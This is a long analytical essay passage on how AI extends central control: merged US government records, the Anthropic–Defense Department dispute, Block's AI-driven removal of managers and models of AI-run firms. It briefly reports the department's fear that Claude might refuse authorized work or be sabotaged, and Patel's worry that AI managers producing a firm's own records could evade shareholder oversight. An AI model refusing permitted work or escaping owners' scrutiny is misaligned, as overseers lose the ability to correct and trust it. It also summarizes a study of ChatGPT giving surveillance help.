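Private companies were already collecting data on individuals when Congress stopped a government data bank. Bassney and Clemens (2023) argue in *When the State Chooses Not to See* that these companies expanded to fill the gap, so the collection of personal data continued.

### How the Privacy Act kept records apart

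The Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal, generally forbids federal agencies from disclosing a person's record without that person's written consent. Agencies must publish a notice describing each system of records, and people can ask to see and correct their own records. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

The Privacy Act has wide exceptions. An agency can share records for a "routine use" that is compatible with its reason for collecting them, and the agency writes the list of routine uses itself. Under a 1988 amendment on computer matching, agencies need a written agreement before they compare files. They generally cannot cut someone's benefits because of a match until they have verified it and given the person a chance to contest it, a safeguard that Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked.

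With so many exceptions, much of the protection came from the work it took to search the records. Suppose an official wants to check 100,000 people against the files of three agencies, and a clerk needs an hour to find each file. The search would take 300,000 hours, or a year's work for 150 clerks, so the official will check only people they have some reason to suspect. If the files are in one database, the search takes seconds and the official can include everyone.

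The Supreme Court recognized in 1989 that privacy is better protected when records are scattered, when it let the FBI withhold a man's compiled criminal record from journalists. Much of the information was already public in courthouses around the country, but the Court considered a summary in one place a much greater intrusion than papers someone would have to hunt for.

### Tax and benefit records

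On 20 March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos". It directed agency heads to give designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records, and to obtain access to data from state programs that receive federal money. Its stated aims were to reduce duplication and detect fraud and overpayments.

An executive order cannot override a law, so judges have had to decide which records agencies may share. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let the Department of Government Efficiency, a team Trump set up to cut spending, use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. Other cases concerned tax and benefit records.

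| Records | Request and stated purpose | Court rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Immigration officials asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people for criminal investigations, and received about 47,000 | November 2025: a judge halted the sharing as unlawful, and the government appealed. February 2026: an appeals court refused to block the underlying agreement in a separate case |
| Medicaid, health insurance for people on low incomes | Immigration officials sought data on about 79 million people to identify and locate immigrants | August 2025: a judge blocked this in 20 states. December 2025: he allowed basic details such as addresses, but not medical records |
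| Food stamps | The Agriculture Department demanded recipients' names, addresses and Social Security numbers from the states to check eligibility and find fraud | October 2025: a judge blocked the demand for the states that had sued |

The tax case shows that a transfer of records is hard to undo. The tax agency gave immigration officials the addresses in August 2025. By law, it could disclose a person's address only if the officials had first supplied one for that person, but it had not properly checked that they had. In February 2026 the judge found that the agency had broken the law about 42,695 times. Another judge barred immigration officials from using the addresses, but by then they had held them for six months.

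### The citizenship-checking system

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system began as a way to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected it to Social Security records so that SAVE could check the citizenship of all Americans, and let states upload voter lists in bulk. The stated purpose was to find noncitizens and dead people on the lists. Several states submitted their entire voter lists, and SAVE wrongly flagged some foreign-born citizens, according to *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (Joffe-Block, 2026).

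Some errors arise because Social Security records can still list people as noncitizens after they have become citizens. When few registered voters are noncitizens, even a low error rate can mean that most of the people flagged are citizens. Suppose a state has five million registered voters, of whom 500 are noncitizens. If the system finds all 500 but also flags one citizen in 2,000, it flags about 2,500 citizens, and five out of six people on the list are entitled to vote.

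On 22 June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the government could not use the expanded system. She found that Congress had expressly prohibited centralizing Americans' personal information in this way, and that the agencies knew it (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). James Percival, Homeland Security's general counsel, replied that the left was fighting to stop the department from solving problems that the left insisted did not exist.

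An appeals court declined to revive the system in early September, according to Martinez (2026) in *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS’s Overhauled Voter Database*. On 25 September the Supreme Court allowed the government to use it, less than six weeks before the midterm elections. The Voter Participation Center (2026), which campaigns to register voters, condemned that decision.

### Palantir's contracts

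The American company Palantir sells software that links an organization's databases. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave it a contract of about $30 million, running to September 2027, for a system called ImmigrationOS. The agency wanted help choosing whom to deport first, tracking people who left the country voluntarily and organizing deportations. That August, the army combined 75 contracts into one agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

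Palantir denies that it is building a master database of Americans, and says its customers control their own data. Its software can make separate databases searchable together without copying them all into one place, partly by using common categories such as "person", "address" and "vehicle". It makes little difference to someone whose records the government searches whether the files are in one database or five, so a rule that forbids only a central database would leave much of the danger in place.

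The lawsuits over tax, Medicaid and food-stamp records limit what agencies can feed into such software, but not how an agency uses Palantir's tools on records it lawfully holds.

### What AI adds to merged records

Merged files do not always show which records belong to the same person. A tax file might list José Luis García Pérez, a clinic J. L. Garcia and a landlord Joe Perez. A shared Social Security number would link these records, but many records lack one. Older matching software scores how similar the names, addresses and birth dates are. Newer AI can also use clues in the text, such as a mention of the same employer and daughter in two records.

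AI can also read notes, tips and court papers that don't fit into the columns of a database. An employee who takes two minutes to read a case note would need more than 1,600 years of full-time work to read 100 million of them. At a tenth of a cent per note, a language model could read them all for $100,000. Homeland Security's inventory of its AI uses includes a Palantir system, in operation since May 2025, that summarizes and translates tips sent to immigration investigators.

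An official can then ask in plain English for a list of, for example, everyone in a county who has missed a tax payment and whose case notes mention a particular church. An AI agent could write the searches, run them and rank the results, so the official would no longer need a programmer, who might have asked what the list was for.

The list may look more reliable than it is. If each entry combines five matches that are each right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about one entry in ten will contain at least one fact about somebody else.

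These tools also work on data that the government buys. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. AI makes this old gap in the law more important because an agency can make little use of a broker's file on millions of phones if it has nobody to go through it. Congress blocked the National Data Center, but private companies now collect some of the personal data that Congress feared the center would hold, and agencies can buy it.

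### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 this gap was part of a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The facts below about their negotiations come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two.

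Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

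Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the department needed Claude for every lawful purpose and that no supplier could have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the department could phone for permission to make an exception. The department later argued that it could not trust Anthropic to deliver future versions of Claude without sabotaging them.

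On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and banned military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth's department had relied on two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond before acting. She noted that the department remained free to choose another supplier. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask. The day after Hegseth made the designation final, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

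In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Defense Department on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work that the department considered authorized. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in department work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since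 2018.

These cases are about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, so they will not settle how it may use AI to watch Americans. Anthropic's restriction was a weak safeguard because the company could neither see violations nor prevent them, and Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He reasonably argued that elected leaders, not a company, should set the limits. But allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to privacy laws whose protection depended partly on searches being slow. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to write rules for military AI into the 2027 defense bill.

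### The case for joining records

Keeping records apart also does harm. In 2023 the federal committee overseeing pandemic spending reported that applicants had used 69,323 questionable Social Security numbers to get $5.4 billion in loans and grants. Checking the numbers against Social Security's files before payment could have stopped many of these loans and grants. Schools use food-stamp records to enrol children for free meals without a separate application, so children do not lose meals because a parent missed a form. Auditors can also compare records to check whether a program treats similar people differently.

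Many of these benefits do not require an agency to share its files. A lender can send Social Security a name, number and birth date and get back only "match" or "no match". A school needs to know which of its pupils qualify for free meals but not how much their parents earn. Detecting organized fraud is harder with such limited sharing, because investigators may have to look for patterns across many people, such as hundreds of claims that share one bank account. Even then, they could search for that pattern without seeing everyone's medical or immigration records.

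### Can AI make the state easier to scrutinize?

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes a more ambitious argument for government AI. Caputo thinks American government has faced a dilemma since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railroads. Complex problems need expert agencies, but courts, Congress and the public struggle to understand what experts do. Judges therefore tend to check whether an agency followed the right procedure, which is easier than checking whether its decision was sound.

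Procedures then accumulate until they make government harder to follow. A recent change to a single number in an air-pollution standard took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and needed a 200-page explanation. Caputo describes this as a lack of "scrutability", meaning how well society can understand the state. It is the reverse of Scott's "legibility", which is how well the state can understand society.

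AI could help because overseers can use it too. A judge's clerk could ask a model which assumptions the pollution limit depends on, and a member of Congress could find out which comments the agency had ignored. Caputo proposes three legal changes:

- Agencies would keep a file on each AI system they use in a decision, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- A big enough change to a model would count as changing the rule it applies, so the agency would have to go through a formal process again.
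- Judges would defer to an agency only if it had properly audited its AI.

Caputo thinks current AI could support the basic version, with testing and legal safeguards. He finds it more speculative that AI might verify whether decisions are right.

His proposals suit decisions that leave a record, such as a pollution limit or a refused benefit. A search of merged records may lead to no formal decision. If an official lists everyone who went to a protest and sends officers to ten of their homes, there is no ruling to appeal, and the other people never learn they were listed. A file on the AI system would show how accurately it matches names, but not whom the official searched for or why. Overseers would need a log of every search, including secret ones, and their own AI to read it.

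Inspectors would also need to improve faster than the agencies they oversee. Suppose agencies run a million searches a year, 100 of them improper, and inspectors review one search in a thousand at random. They will probably miss all 100. If AI makes both sides a hundred times more productive, inspectors will still review one search in a thousand, but they will catch only about ten of 10,000 improper searches. Targeted reviews would do better if officials could not edit the logs.

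Finding an improper search is useful only if someone can stop the next one. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from being fired by the president. Caputo points out that the ruling clarifies who is responsible for what agencies do. The ruling also makes it riskier to rely on auditors inside the executive branch, since a president may be able to dismiss those who find fault. Auditors who answer to Congress or the courts would be safer, but they would need access before agencies transfer records, because a court cannot undo what officials have already learned from them.

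Even good oversight may end while the records remain, as the confidentiality of census answers did in 1942. AI scrutiny would outweigh the risk of merged records only if it could survive a government that wanted to end it, or if agencies kept the most dangerous records separate in case it could not.

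## Block's plan to replace management layers with AI

A federal agency needs legal authority to merge its records with another agency's, but a company can combine records of its own work with far fewer obstacles. Block, the American payments company that owns Square and Cash App, wants AI to use such records to do much of what its middle managers did. In February 2026 it announced it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000, according to City AM's *Block slashes 4,000 jobs in latest AI warning*. At the end of March its head, Jack Dorsey, and the investor Roelof Botha published an essay on how the smaller company would work.

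### Hierarchy as a way to move information

Dorsey and Botha argue in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* that organizations have layers because one leader can manage only three to eight people. Their first example is the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten of these groups made a century, six centuries made a cohort, and ten cohorts made a legion of about 5,000. Each commander summarized reports from below and passed on orders from above. McCallum's railroad worked in much the same way, and Dorsey and Botha think most companies still do. (The Roman numbers fit their rule badly, since a centurion had ten groups under him.)

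Some technology companies have tried using less hierarchy. Spotify returned to more conventional management as it grew, Zappos lost many employees, and Valve's flat structure was hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. Dorsey and Botha think large companies go back to hierarchy because nothing else could move information through the company. They expect AI to do this, using two models.

The "company world model" would be an up-to-date picture, maintained by AI, of what each team at Block is building and what is holding it up. The AI would draw on employees' decisions, discussions, code and plans, which already exist as records that software can read because employees work remotely. An engineer waiting for another team's code could then ask the system when it will be ready, without going through two managers.

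The customer model would draw on payments, which Block sees from buyers through Cash App and from sellers through Square. If a restaurant's cash is running low before a seasonal dip in sales, the system could put together a short-term loan without a product manager designing it, adjust the repayments, and offer the loan before the owner starts looking for one. When the system cannot solve a customer's problem because Block lacks the necessary service, Block would learn what to build next.

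Payments show what people did but not why, although Dorsey and Botha call money "the most honest signal in the world". They suggest that the system could detect a change in someone's spending, infer a move to a new city and offer a card with rewards for the new neighbourhood. But the person might be staying near a sick relative. A wrong guess about rewards does little harm, but a loan based on one could leave a restaurant with a debt it cannot repay.

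Block's staff would have three kinds of role:

- Individual contributors build and run one part of the system, and get from the company model the context that a manager used to provide.
- Directly responsible individuals take on a problem, such as merchants leaving, for perhaps 90 days and can draw on several teams to solve it.
- Player-coaches do technical work themselves and help their colleagues develop.

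People would still make ethical decisions and handle new or high-stakes situations, but Block would have no permanent layer of middle managers. Dorsey and Botha warn that the change is at an early stage and that parts of it will probably break before they work.

### What has happened since the cuts

According to Fortune (2026), Dorsey said on a podcast that Block's leaders had asked how few people they needed to keep services running, satisfy regulators, and meet growth commitments while rebuilding the company around AI. They settled on cutting about 40% of staff.

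Block may also have had too many employees. It had 13,000 in late 2023, when Dorsey wrote that the company had grown much faster than its business, and it cut almost 2,000 jobs in two rounds before 2026, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer and chief operating officer, told Fortune she did not think the February cuts were about "bloat".

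Block's first figures after the cuts were good. In a May letter to shareholders, part of Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), Dorsey reported that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to live code as in January. If Block had cut 40% of its engineers, this would mean about 50% more changes in total. The rate of incidents after a change had fallen by more than 70% in a year, which Dorsey credited to AI and a broader effort on reliability. A tool called Builderbot was making 15% of the changes, with people deciding only whether to release them.

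In July, Block released Buzz, a workspace that employees share with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Buzz logs each agent's actions under that agent's own identity (PYMNTS, *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees*, 2026). In August, Dorsey told investors that the reorganization was "definitely on track" and that Buzz was probably the best example of the shared memory Block was building for the whole company (transcript in Statementdog, *Block, Inc. (XYZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). His main evidence was how quickly small teams were releasing products, which only indirectly supports the idea that AI can coordinate thousands of people.

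Gross profit in the third quarter was about $3.2 billion, up 22% from a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the improvement in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending, so the results do not show how much the new structure contributed.

On 4 November Block told more employees they were losing their jobs, Baller Alert reports, relaying Business Insider. Block did not disclose how many. In its notice, it mentioned better tools for routine tasks and some new reporting lines, but did not specifically mention AI. In February Dorsey had justified making a single large cut by writing that repeated rounds of layoffs destroy morale and trust.

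One woman lost her job in the first cut after only weeks working on Goose, Block's own AI agent, Fortune reported. A former product employee told the Guardian that some work still needed human judgement and long-term vision, according to HCAMag's *Inside Block's major lay-off*. People who have lost their jobs may judge the plan harshly, and executives have an incentive to praise it, so neither group's account is strong evidence of whether the remaining staff coordinate better without managers.

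### Fewer people or a longer reach?

Ahuja measures Block's progress by gross profit per employee, which was $1 million in 2025 and which the company expects to reach about $2 million in 2026. Most of that increase comes from having fewer employees, since cutting four in ten would have raised the figure to about $1.7 million even if gross profit had not grown.

Block has mainly replaced workers with AI, or cut workers it did not need, rather than using AI to grow. Dorsey now directs about 4,000 fewer people. Cash App's monthly users grew by only 3% in the year to June, so Block was not serving many more customers either.

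There are some signs that Block's reach is growing. Cash App's consumer lending was 59% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, despite the smaller staff. By May, more than a million sellers had access to Managerbot, which warns them about problems such as rising food or staffing costs. Block could hardly employ enough people to monitor a million businesses. But sellers can ignore Managerbot's advice, and Cash App's lending was already growing quickly before the reorganization.

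Growth without new managers would be stronger evidence that AI can let institutions grow larger. For instance, Block might buy a competitor with 4,000 employees and run the combined company with the managers it has now.

### Who gains control

Dorsey and Botha say that staff at the "edge" of the company, where it deals with customers, will be free to act without waiting for instructions. This is plausible where the company model supplies facts, as ERP did for plant managers, but less so where it gives instructions, as the software at Mrs. Fields did. Block's plan includes both. The engineer learns what another team is doing and can decide how to respond, but the product manager no longer decides which loan to offer the restaurant.

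The same records let executives see much more of what employees do. If a project is two weeks late, a manager might report the delay without mentioning that a new engineer caused it. With a complete company model, Dorsey could look up the engineer's messages and code the same afternoon. Managers who filter information sometimes hide serious problems, but they also protect people from punishment for small mistakes. Removing these managers reduces control loss but also removes that protection.

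The new freedom may also be easy to withdraw. A department head who has been in the job for ten years has loyal staff and knows things the chief executive does not, so overruling them is risky. Someone who has borrowed a team for 90 days is in a weaker position. Dorsey and Botha do not explain who would assign these temporary roles, who would set the AI's goals, or whether an engineer could see as much of the company model as Dorsey can. If Dorsey decides all of this, employees could have more freedom in their daily work but less power to resist him on important decisions.

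Dorsey chairs the board that could restrain him. Its lead independent director is Botha, whose firm, Sequoia Capital, invested in Block years ago, according to Payments Dive. Outside directors are supposed to question management's plans on behalf of shareholders, but Botha helped write this one. He may understand it better than other directors would, but he also has a stake in defending it.

### Other companies that have removed layers

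Dorsey says other businesses can copy Block's strategy, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026). Some companies were already removing managers. Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025, partly to remove layers of management, and Meta's AI team has 50 employees for each manager, according to *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026).

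*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), by the economist Alex Farach, cites two studies with larger samples. Ewens and Giroud studied more than 3,100 American public firms and found that they reduced their management layers after adopting AI. Babina and colleagues found that firms investing in AI shifted towards flatter structures, with proportionally fewer middle and senior employees.

These findings make Block's reorganization look less unusual, but they do not show who gained control. A manager with 50 subordinates may have to leave most of them alone, or may use software to check on all 50 every day.

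### Managers as problem-solvers

Dorsey and Botha treat managers mainly as people who pass on information. In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, which Bloom and colleagues built on, managers instead solve problems that are too expensive to teach every worker to solve.

If a firm has 20 workers and learning to solve the hardest fifth of problems takes two years, training everyone would take 40 years of work. Training one manager would take two, and the workers could then ask the manager for help. If answering each worker's questions takes a twentieth of the manager's time, one manager is just enough for all 20. An AI system that only relays status reports would free some of the manager's time, but the workers would still need someone who knew the answers.

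*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models AI agents that can either do a worker's job or advise workers. The agents all have the same fixed level of knowledge, and each can replace a human who knows as much. An AI adviser therefore could not solve a problem that an AI worker had failed to solve, so a firm with a layer of workers and a layer of advisers always keeps people in at least one of them.

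*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI makes convincing mistakes, so people have to check its work, which they can do only in subjects they know. In all four ways of using AI that the paper models, the number of workers per expert first falls and later rises as AI improves.

The table shows how this can happen when AI takes over workers' routine tasks. The numbers are illustrative and assume each manager can solve 40 hard problems a day.

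| Stage | Workers | Hard problems sent up per day | Managers | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 200 | 5 | 20 |
| AI does easy tasks and workers check them | 70 | 200 | 5 | 14 |
| Better AI and more skilled workers | 70 | 80 | 2 | 35 |

In the second stage, each manager directs fewer people but handles as many problems as before, so the organization's reach has not necessarily shrunk. Xu and colleagues warn that companies that flatten their hierarchies too early may lack experts when they most need them to check quality and handle exceptions, a risk Block may be taking.

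Farach asks how far spans can widen if AI takes over routine coordination. In his model each subordinate uses up a share *c* of a manager's time, so the largest possible span is 1/*c*. AI reduces that share according to

*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*)/(1 + γ*K*),

where *c*₀ is the share without AI, *K* is the amount of AI the firm has, and γ is how effectively it saves time. The floor, *f*, is the time that consequential decisions still require. A newspaper's AI tools might draft routine stories, for example, while an editor still has to decide whether to print a contested one.

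With Farach's illustrative values of 0.3 for *c*₀ and 0.06 for *f*, his formulas give these results for a firm with 6,000 workers:

| γ*K* | Span with floor | Layers with floor | Span without floor | Layers without floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 8 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 10 | 12 | 4 | 37 | 3 |
| 100 | 16 | 4 | 337 | 2 |

The floor caps the span at about 17, so the firm needs four layers however much AI it buys. If there is no floor, spans widen without limit as the firm adds AI. If AI also saves more time for the most skilled managers, the number of people they can manage grows fastest, which could leave a few people directing a large part of the firm.

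Farach assumed the floors rather than measuring them. He cites a benchmark in which AI models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21.0% of the time when it would emerge from substantial later work. This suggests that some decisions are still hard for AI, but it does not show how much of a manager's time those decisions take or how long they will stay hard. Dorsey and Botha also want people to make high-stakes decisions, but they expect staff at the edge to make them without needing much of a superior's time.

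### Copies of one executive

These models keep some humans in the firm. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the writer Wei Dai considers a company whose workers are all artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that can do almost anything a human can. He argues that if they all tried to do what the chief executive wants, the company could grow far larger than any today.

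Dai starts with the advantages large companies already have, such as spreading fixed costs over more customers. Mergers between monopolies can also prevent waste. For example, a mill might make flour for $1 a bag but charge $2. A bakery that could earn only $1.50 from another bag won't buy it, although both could gain from a price between $1 and $1.50. If one company owned both, it could supply the flour at cost and bake the bread.

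One reason companies do not keep merging is that the people inside them want different things. Employees seek promotion, hide mistakes and defend their departments, and managers spend time and money watching them. Dai thinks these costs grow faster than the number of employees. AGI workers with the same aims would remove nearly all of these costs, so he sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run a whole economy. He fears that some countries would see this, nationalize everything and put it under an AGI that obeys a supreme leader or a small group. Other countries might then be unable to compete.

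This would be an extreme concentration of power, but the argument depends on making AGIs reliably share one person's aims. Even with shared aims, a planner would not know what customers will want from a product that nobody has offered yet. Dai had also suggested earlier that separate AGIs might coordinate very easily. If they can, the mill and the bakery could agree on a better price without merging, which would weaken one of the main reasons for a giant firm.

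In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines in more detail how such a company might work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, so copies of an "AI Sundar" would replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. More copies would review every code change and answer every customer, and a central "mega-Sundar" would learn from all of them. Computing power would then limit how much one executive could oversee, and Patel thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year on the central AI alone.

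Identical copies would have no use for Garicano's kind of hierarchy, because a manager would know nothing its workers didn't. Patel's company avoids this by giving the central AI much more computing power and training smaller copies as specialists. Its managers would work towards the same goals and could share what they know almost perfectly, so there would be very little control loss. But they would also share their mistakes. If AI Sundar misreads a regulation, every department may break the law, rather than only the one a human manager runs.

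Patel is 25% confident that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and he does not think one company must take over the economy. He argues, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, that internal planning needs an outside test of success, which profits and losses now provide. A company that grows too large may plan very efficiently for goals that no longer match what customers want. He expects markets to keep selecting between firms, although better AI may let firms grow much larger before this mismatch becomes a problem.

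He also expects owners to have more trouble controlling the company, because its AI managers would know nearly everything about the business while shareholders would know as little as they do today. Lorenzo de' Medici had this problem with a few bank branches, but he could ask a former partner who understood them. Shareholders could use AI to examine the accounts, but the company's AI managers would have produced the records. Human employees can also warn outsiders, as a Centrelink worker did about Robodebt, but if every employee were a copy of the chief executive, there might be nobody inside who wanted to.

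## What the cases share, and which AI capabilities matter most

The table compares the eight cases since the Erie Railroad. The delay is the time from a technology's first practical use to its first large effect on how much one centre could oversee.

| Case | Limit it lifted | What else it needed | Delay | Where control moved | What still limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-entry bookkeeping | Owners could not check distant branches | Partnership contracts, a common ledger layout | About 80 years in Florence | Up, to absent owners | Owners' time and understanding |
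| Punched cards | Clerks could not match millions of records | A pension law, numbered accounts, thousands of clerks | About 45 years | Up, to national agencies | Punching cards and tracing errors |
| Company-wide software | Departments' records did not agree | Common part numbers and procedures | About 30 years after firms bought computers | Down to plant managers with ERP, up at Mrs. Fields and Walmart | Events that someone on the spot had to handle |
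| Planning by computer | Planners could not calculate fast enough | Honest reports, cooperative ministries | No large effect | Hardly at all | False figures, political resistance |
| Robodebt and Horizon | Staff could not examine every case | Power to collect debts and prosecute | About a year for Robodebt | Up, from case officers and postmasters | Lawsuits, years later |
| Chinese surveillance | Police could not search all records and footage for one person | Identity numbers, informants, party committees | Ten years or more | Up, to police and party authorities | People to follow up alerts |
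| Merged US records | Searching separate files took too long | An executive order, court rulings | About 60 years, mainly for legal and political reasons | Up, from separate agencies and states | Courts, matching errors |
| Block | Managers had to pass information on | Digital records of daily work | Too early to tell | Unclear | High-stakes decisions |

Where the technology worked, counting, matching or searching became easy, and the organization was then usually limited by something else, most often a shortage of people to act on the results. That helps explain why technologies of control so often led organizations to hire more staff.

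The long delays came mainly from the time organizations needed to agree on standard forms, number people and parts, and obtain legal powers, rather than from the machines. Robodebt took only about a year because the department already had the records and used income averaging without legal authority. AI can use the records and powers that earlier systems left behind, so it will probably take effect faster than punched cards did where an institution already has the authority to act or doesn't wait for it.

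Local people tended to gain control when a system gave them facts and to lose it to headquarters when it gave them instructions. Either way, headquarters could usually watch them more closely. When a system failed or stopped, it was often because somebody with the power to refuse it, such as a ministry or a court, did so.

### Reading every record

Hollerith's machines could count and match facts only after a clerk had punched them onto cards, whereas a language model can work directly from letters, case notes and online posts.

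*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can identify people from what they write. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of the 338 users. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer in most of the others. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

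They also built a system for matching two large sets of profiles. One model picks out clues such as a person's job and interests, a search finds similar profiles, and a more capable model compares the most likely candidates. When its threshold was set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the true matches. An older statistical method found 0.1%. The search alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from the model's comparison of the candidates.

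Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator would recognize the same clues. AI's advantage is its low cost, so an agency that could previously afford to investigate only a few suspects can now investigate thousands of people.

These figures probably overstate how many truly anonymous people AI could identify, since someone who links an account to their real name may not be trying to hide. Everyone in the main matching tests also had a match to find, and an agency will make more false matches when it searches for people who are not in its files. AI is also limited to information that somebody has recorded.

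Building such a system no longer requires much expertise. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave usable help with 33 of 55 direct requests about surveillance. The help included how to profile individuals and how to run facial recognition on 500 camera feeds at once.

### Codifying tacit knowledge

The expert system at Mrs. Fields used rules drawn from human expertise, but experts often cannot explain how they do their work. AI may be able to learn their methods by watching them.

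Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on maths tutoring. They gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations in which a child made a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The model wrote guidance on how experts respond. Earlier researchers had produced similar guidance by interviewing four expert tutors. Cho and colleagues then asked people with no experience of maths tutoring to reply to new mistakes, and compared their replies with an expert's on a ten-point scale.

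| Guidance the novices received | Average gap behind experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 points |
| From the model, after reading experts' replies | –0.09 points (slightly ahead) |

GPT-4o also scored the replies, with human tutors' ratings as a check. The model's guidance made novices sound more caring but did not make their replies significantly more useful than the interview-based guidance did. One brief task cannot show that AI could codify a surgeon's or a factory manager's skill.

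Workers may also keep their knowledge to themselves. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals complete a realistic task, such as handling a complaint about a manager, and asked whether their employer could reuse what they had shown. Thirty of the 31 told that human colleagues would use it agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 told that AI would.

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) found a similar reluctance in a survey of 1,039 American workers. Over 80% said they had undocumented knowledge about dealing with clients or managing projects. Those who learned that records of their work could train AI became less willing to share what they knew. Most wanted the right to sell their own data, but the paper's model shows that this could backfire. If two workers know the same things and one sells, the employer needs the other less, a problem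 that bargaining as a group avoids.

Workers' reluctance matters less where employers already record the work. In an international survey that Cullen and colleagues cite, about 90% of American firms monitored their workers, and most of those that collected data gave workers no way to opt out. Employers can also reward workers for sharing what they know. In *Creating AI Coworkers*, Cullen is following a consulting firm whose employees have been training AI agents on their own knowledge since July 2026, half of them in return for recognition and better chances of promotion.

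Codified knowledge also goes out of date. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI favours large firms in fields where knowledge is stable, but that in fast-changing fields the cost of rewriting internal systems grows faster than the firm does. Headquarters may also not understand the knowledge it owns. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026) describes how a model can hold know-how that is as hard to put into words as an expert's.

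### Condensing reports without intermediaries

Cybersyn tried to show officials only the unusual changes in each factory's figures, so they could skip the monthly reports. AI could do this with written reports too. In the earlier example of a firm with six layers of managers, only about half the information reached the top, so a single AI summary that kept 70% would preserve more.

The advantage shrinks if the organization produces more text than one model can take in at once. It then needs several models that report to each other, and control loss returns. *Silo-Bench* (2026) measures this loss by dividing the information for a problem among several AI agents and comparing them with one agent that has all of it. Teams of two performed 15–49% worse than the single agent, and teams of 50 performed 80–100% worse on the harder problems.

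These problems have correct answers, so researchers can tell when something is missing, but a minister who reads a summary of 10,000 reports usually can't. The minister's limited time also restricts how much even a good summary can help. At one line per report, the summary would still be 10,000 lines long, so the model's selection determines which information never reaches the minister.

### Applying rules to each case

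Robodebt applied one formula to everyone. A language model could instead read a letter showing when the woman lost her job and apply the law to her actual earnings, then do the same for a million other people, each with different circumstances.

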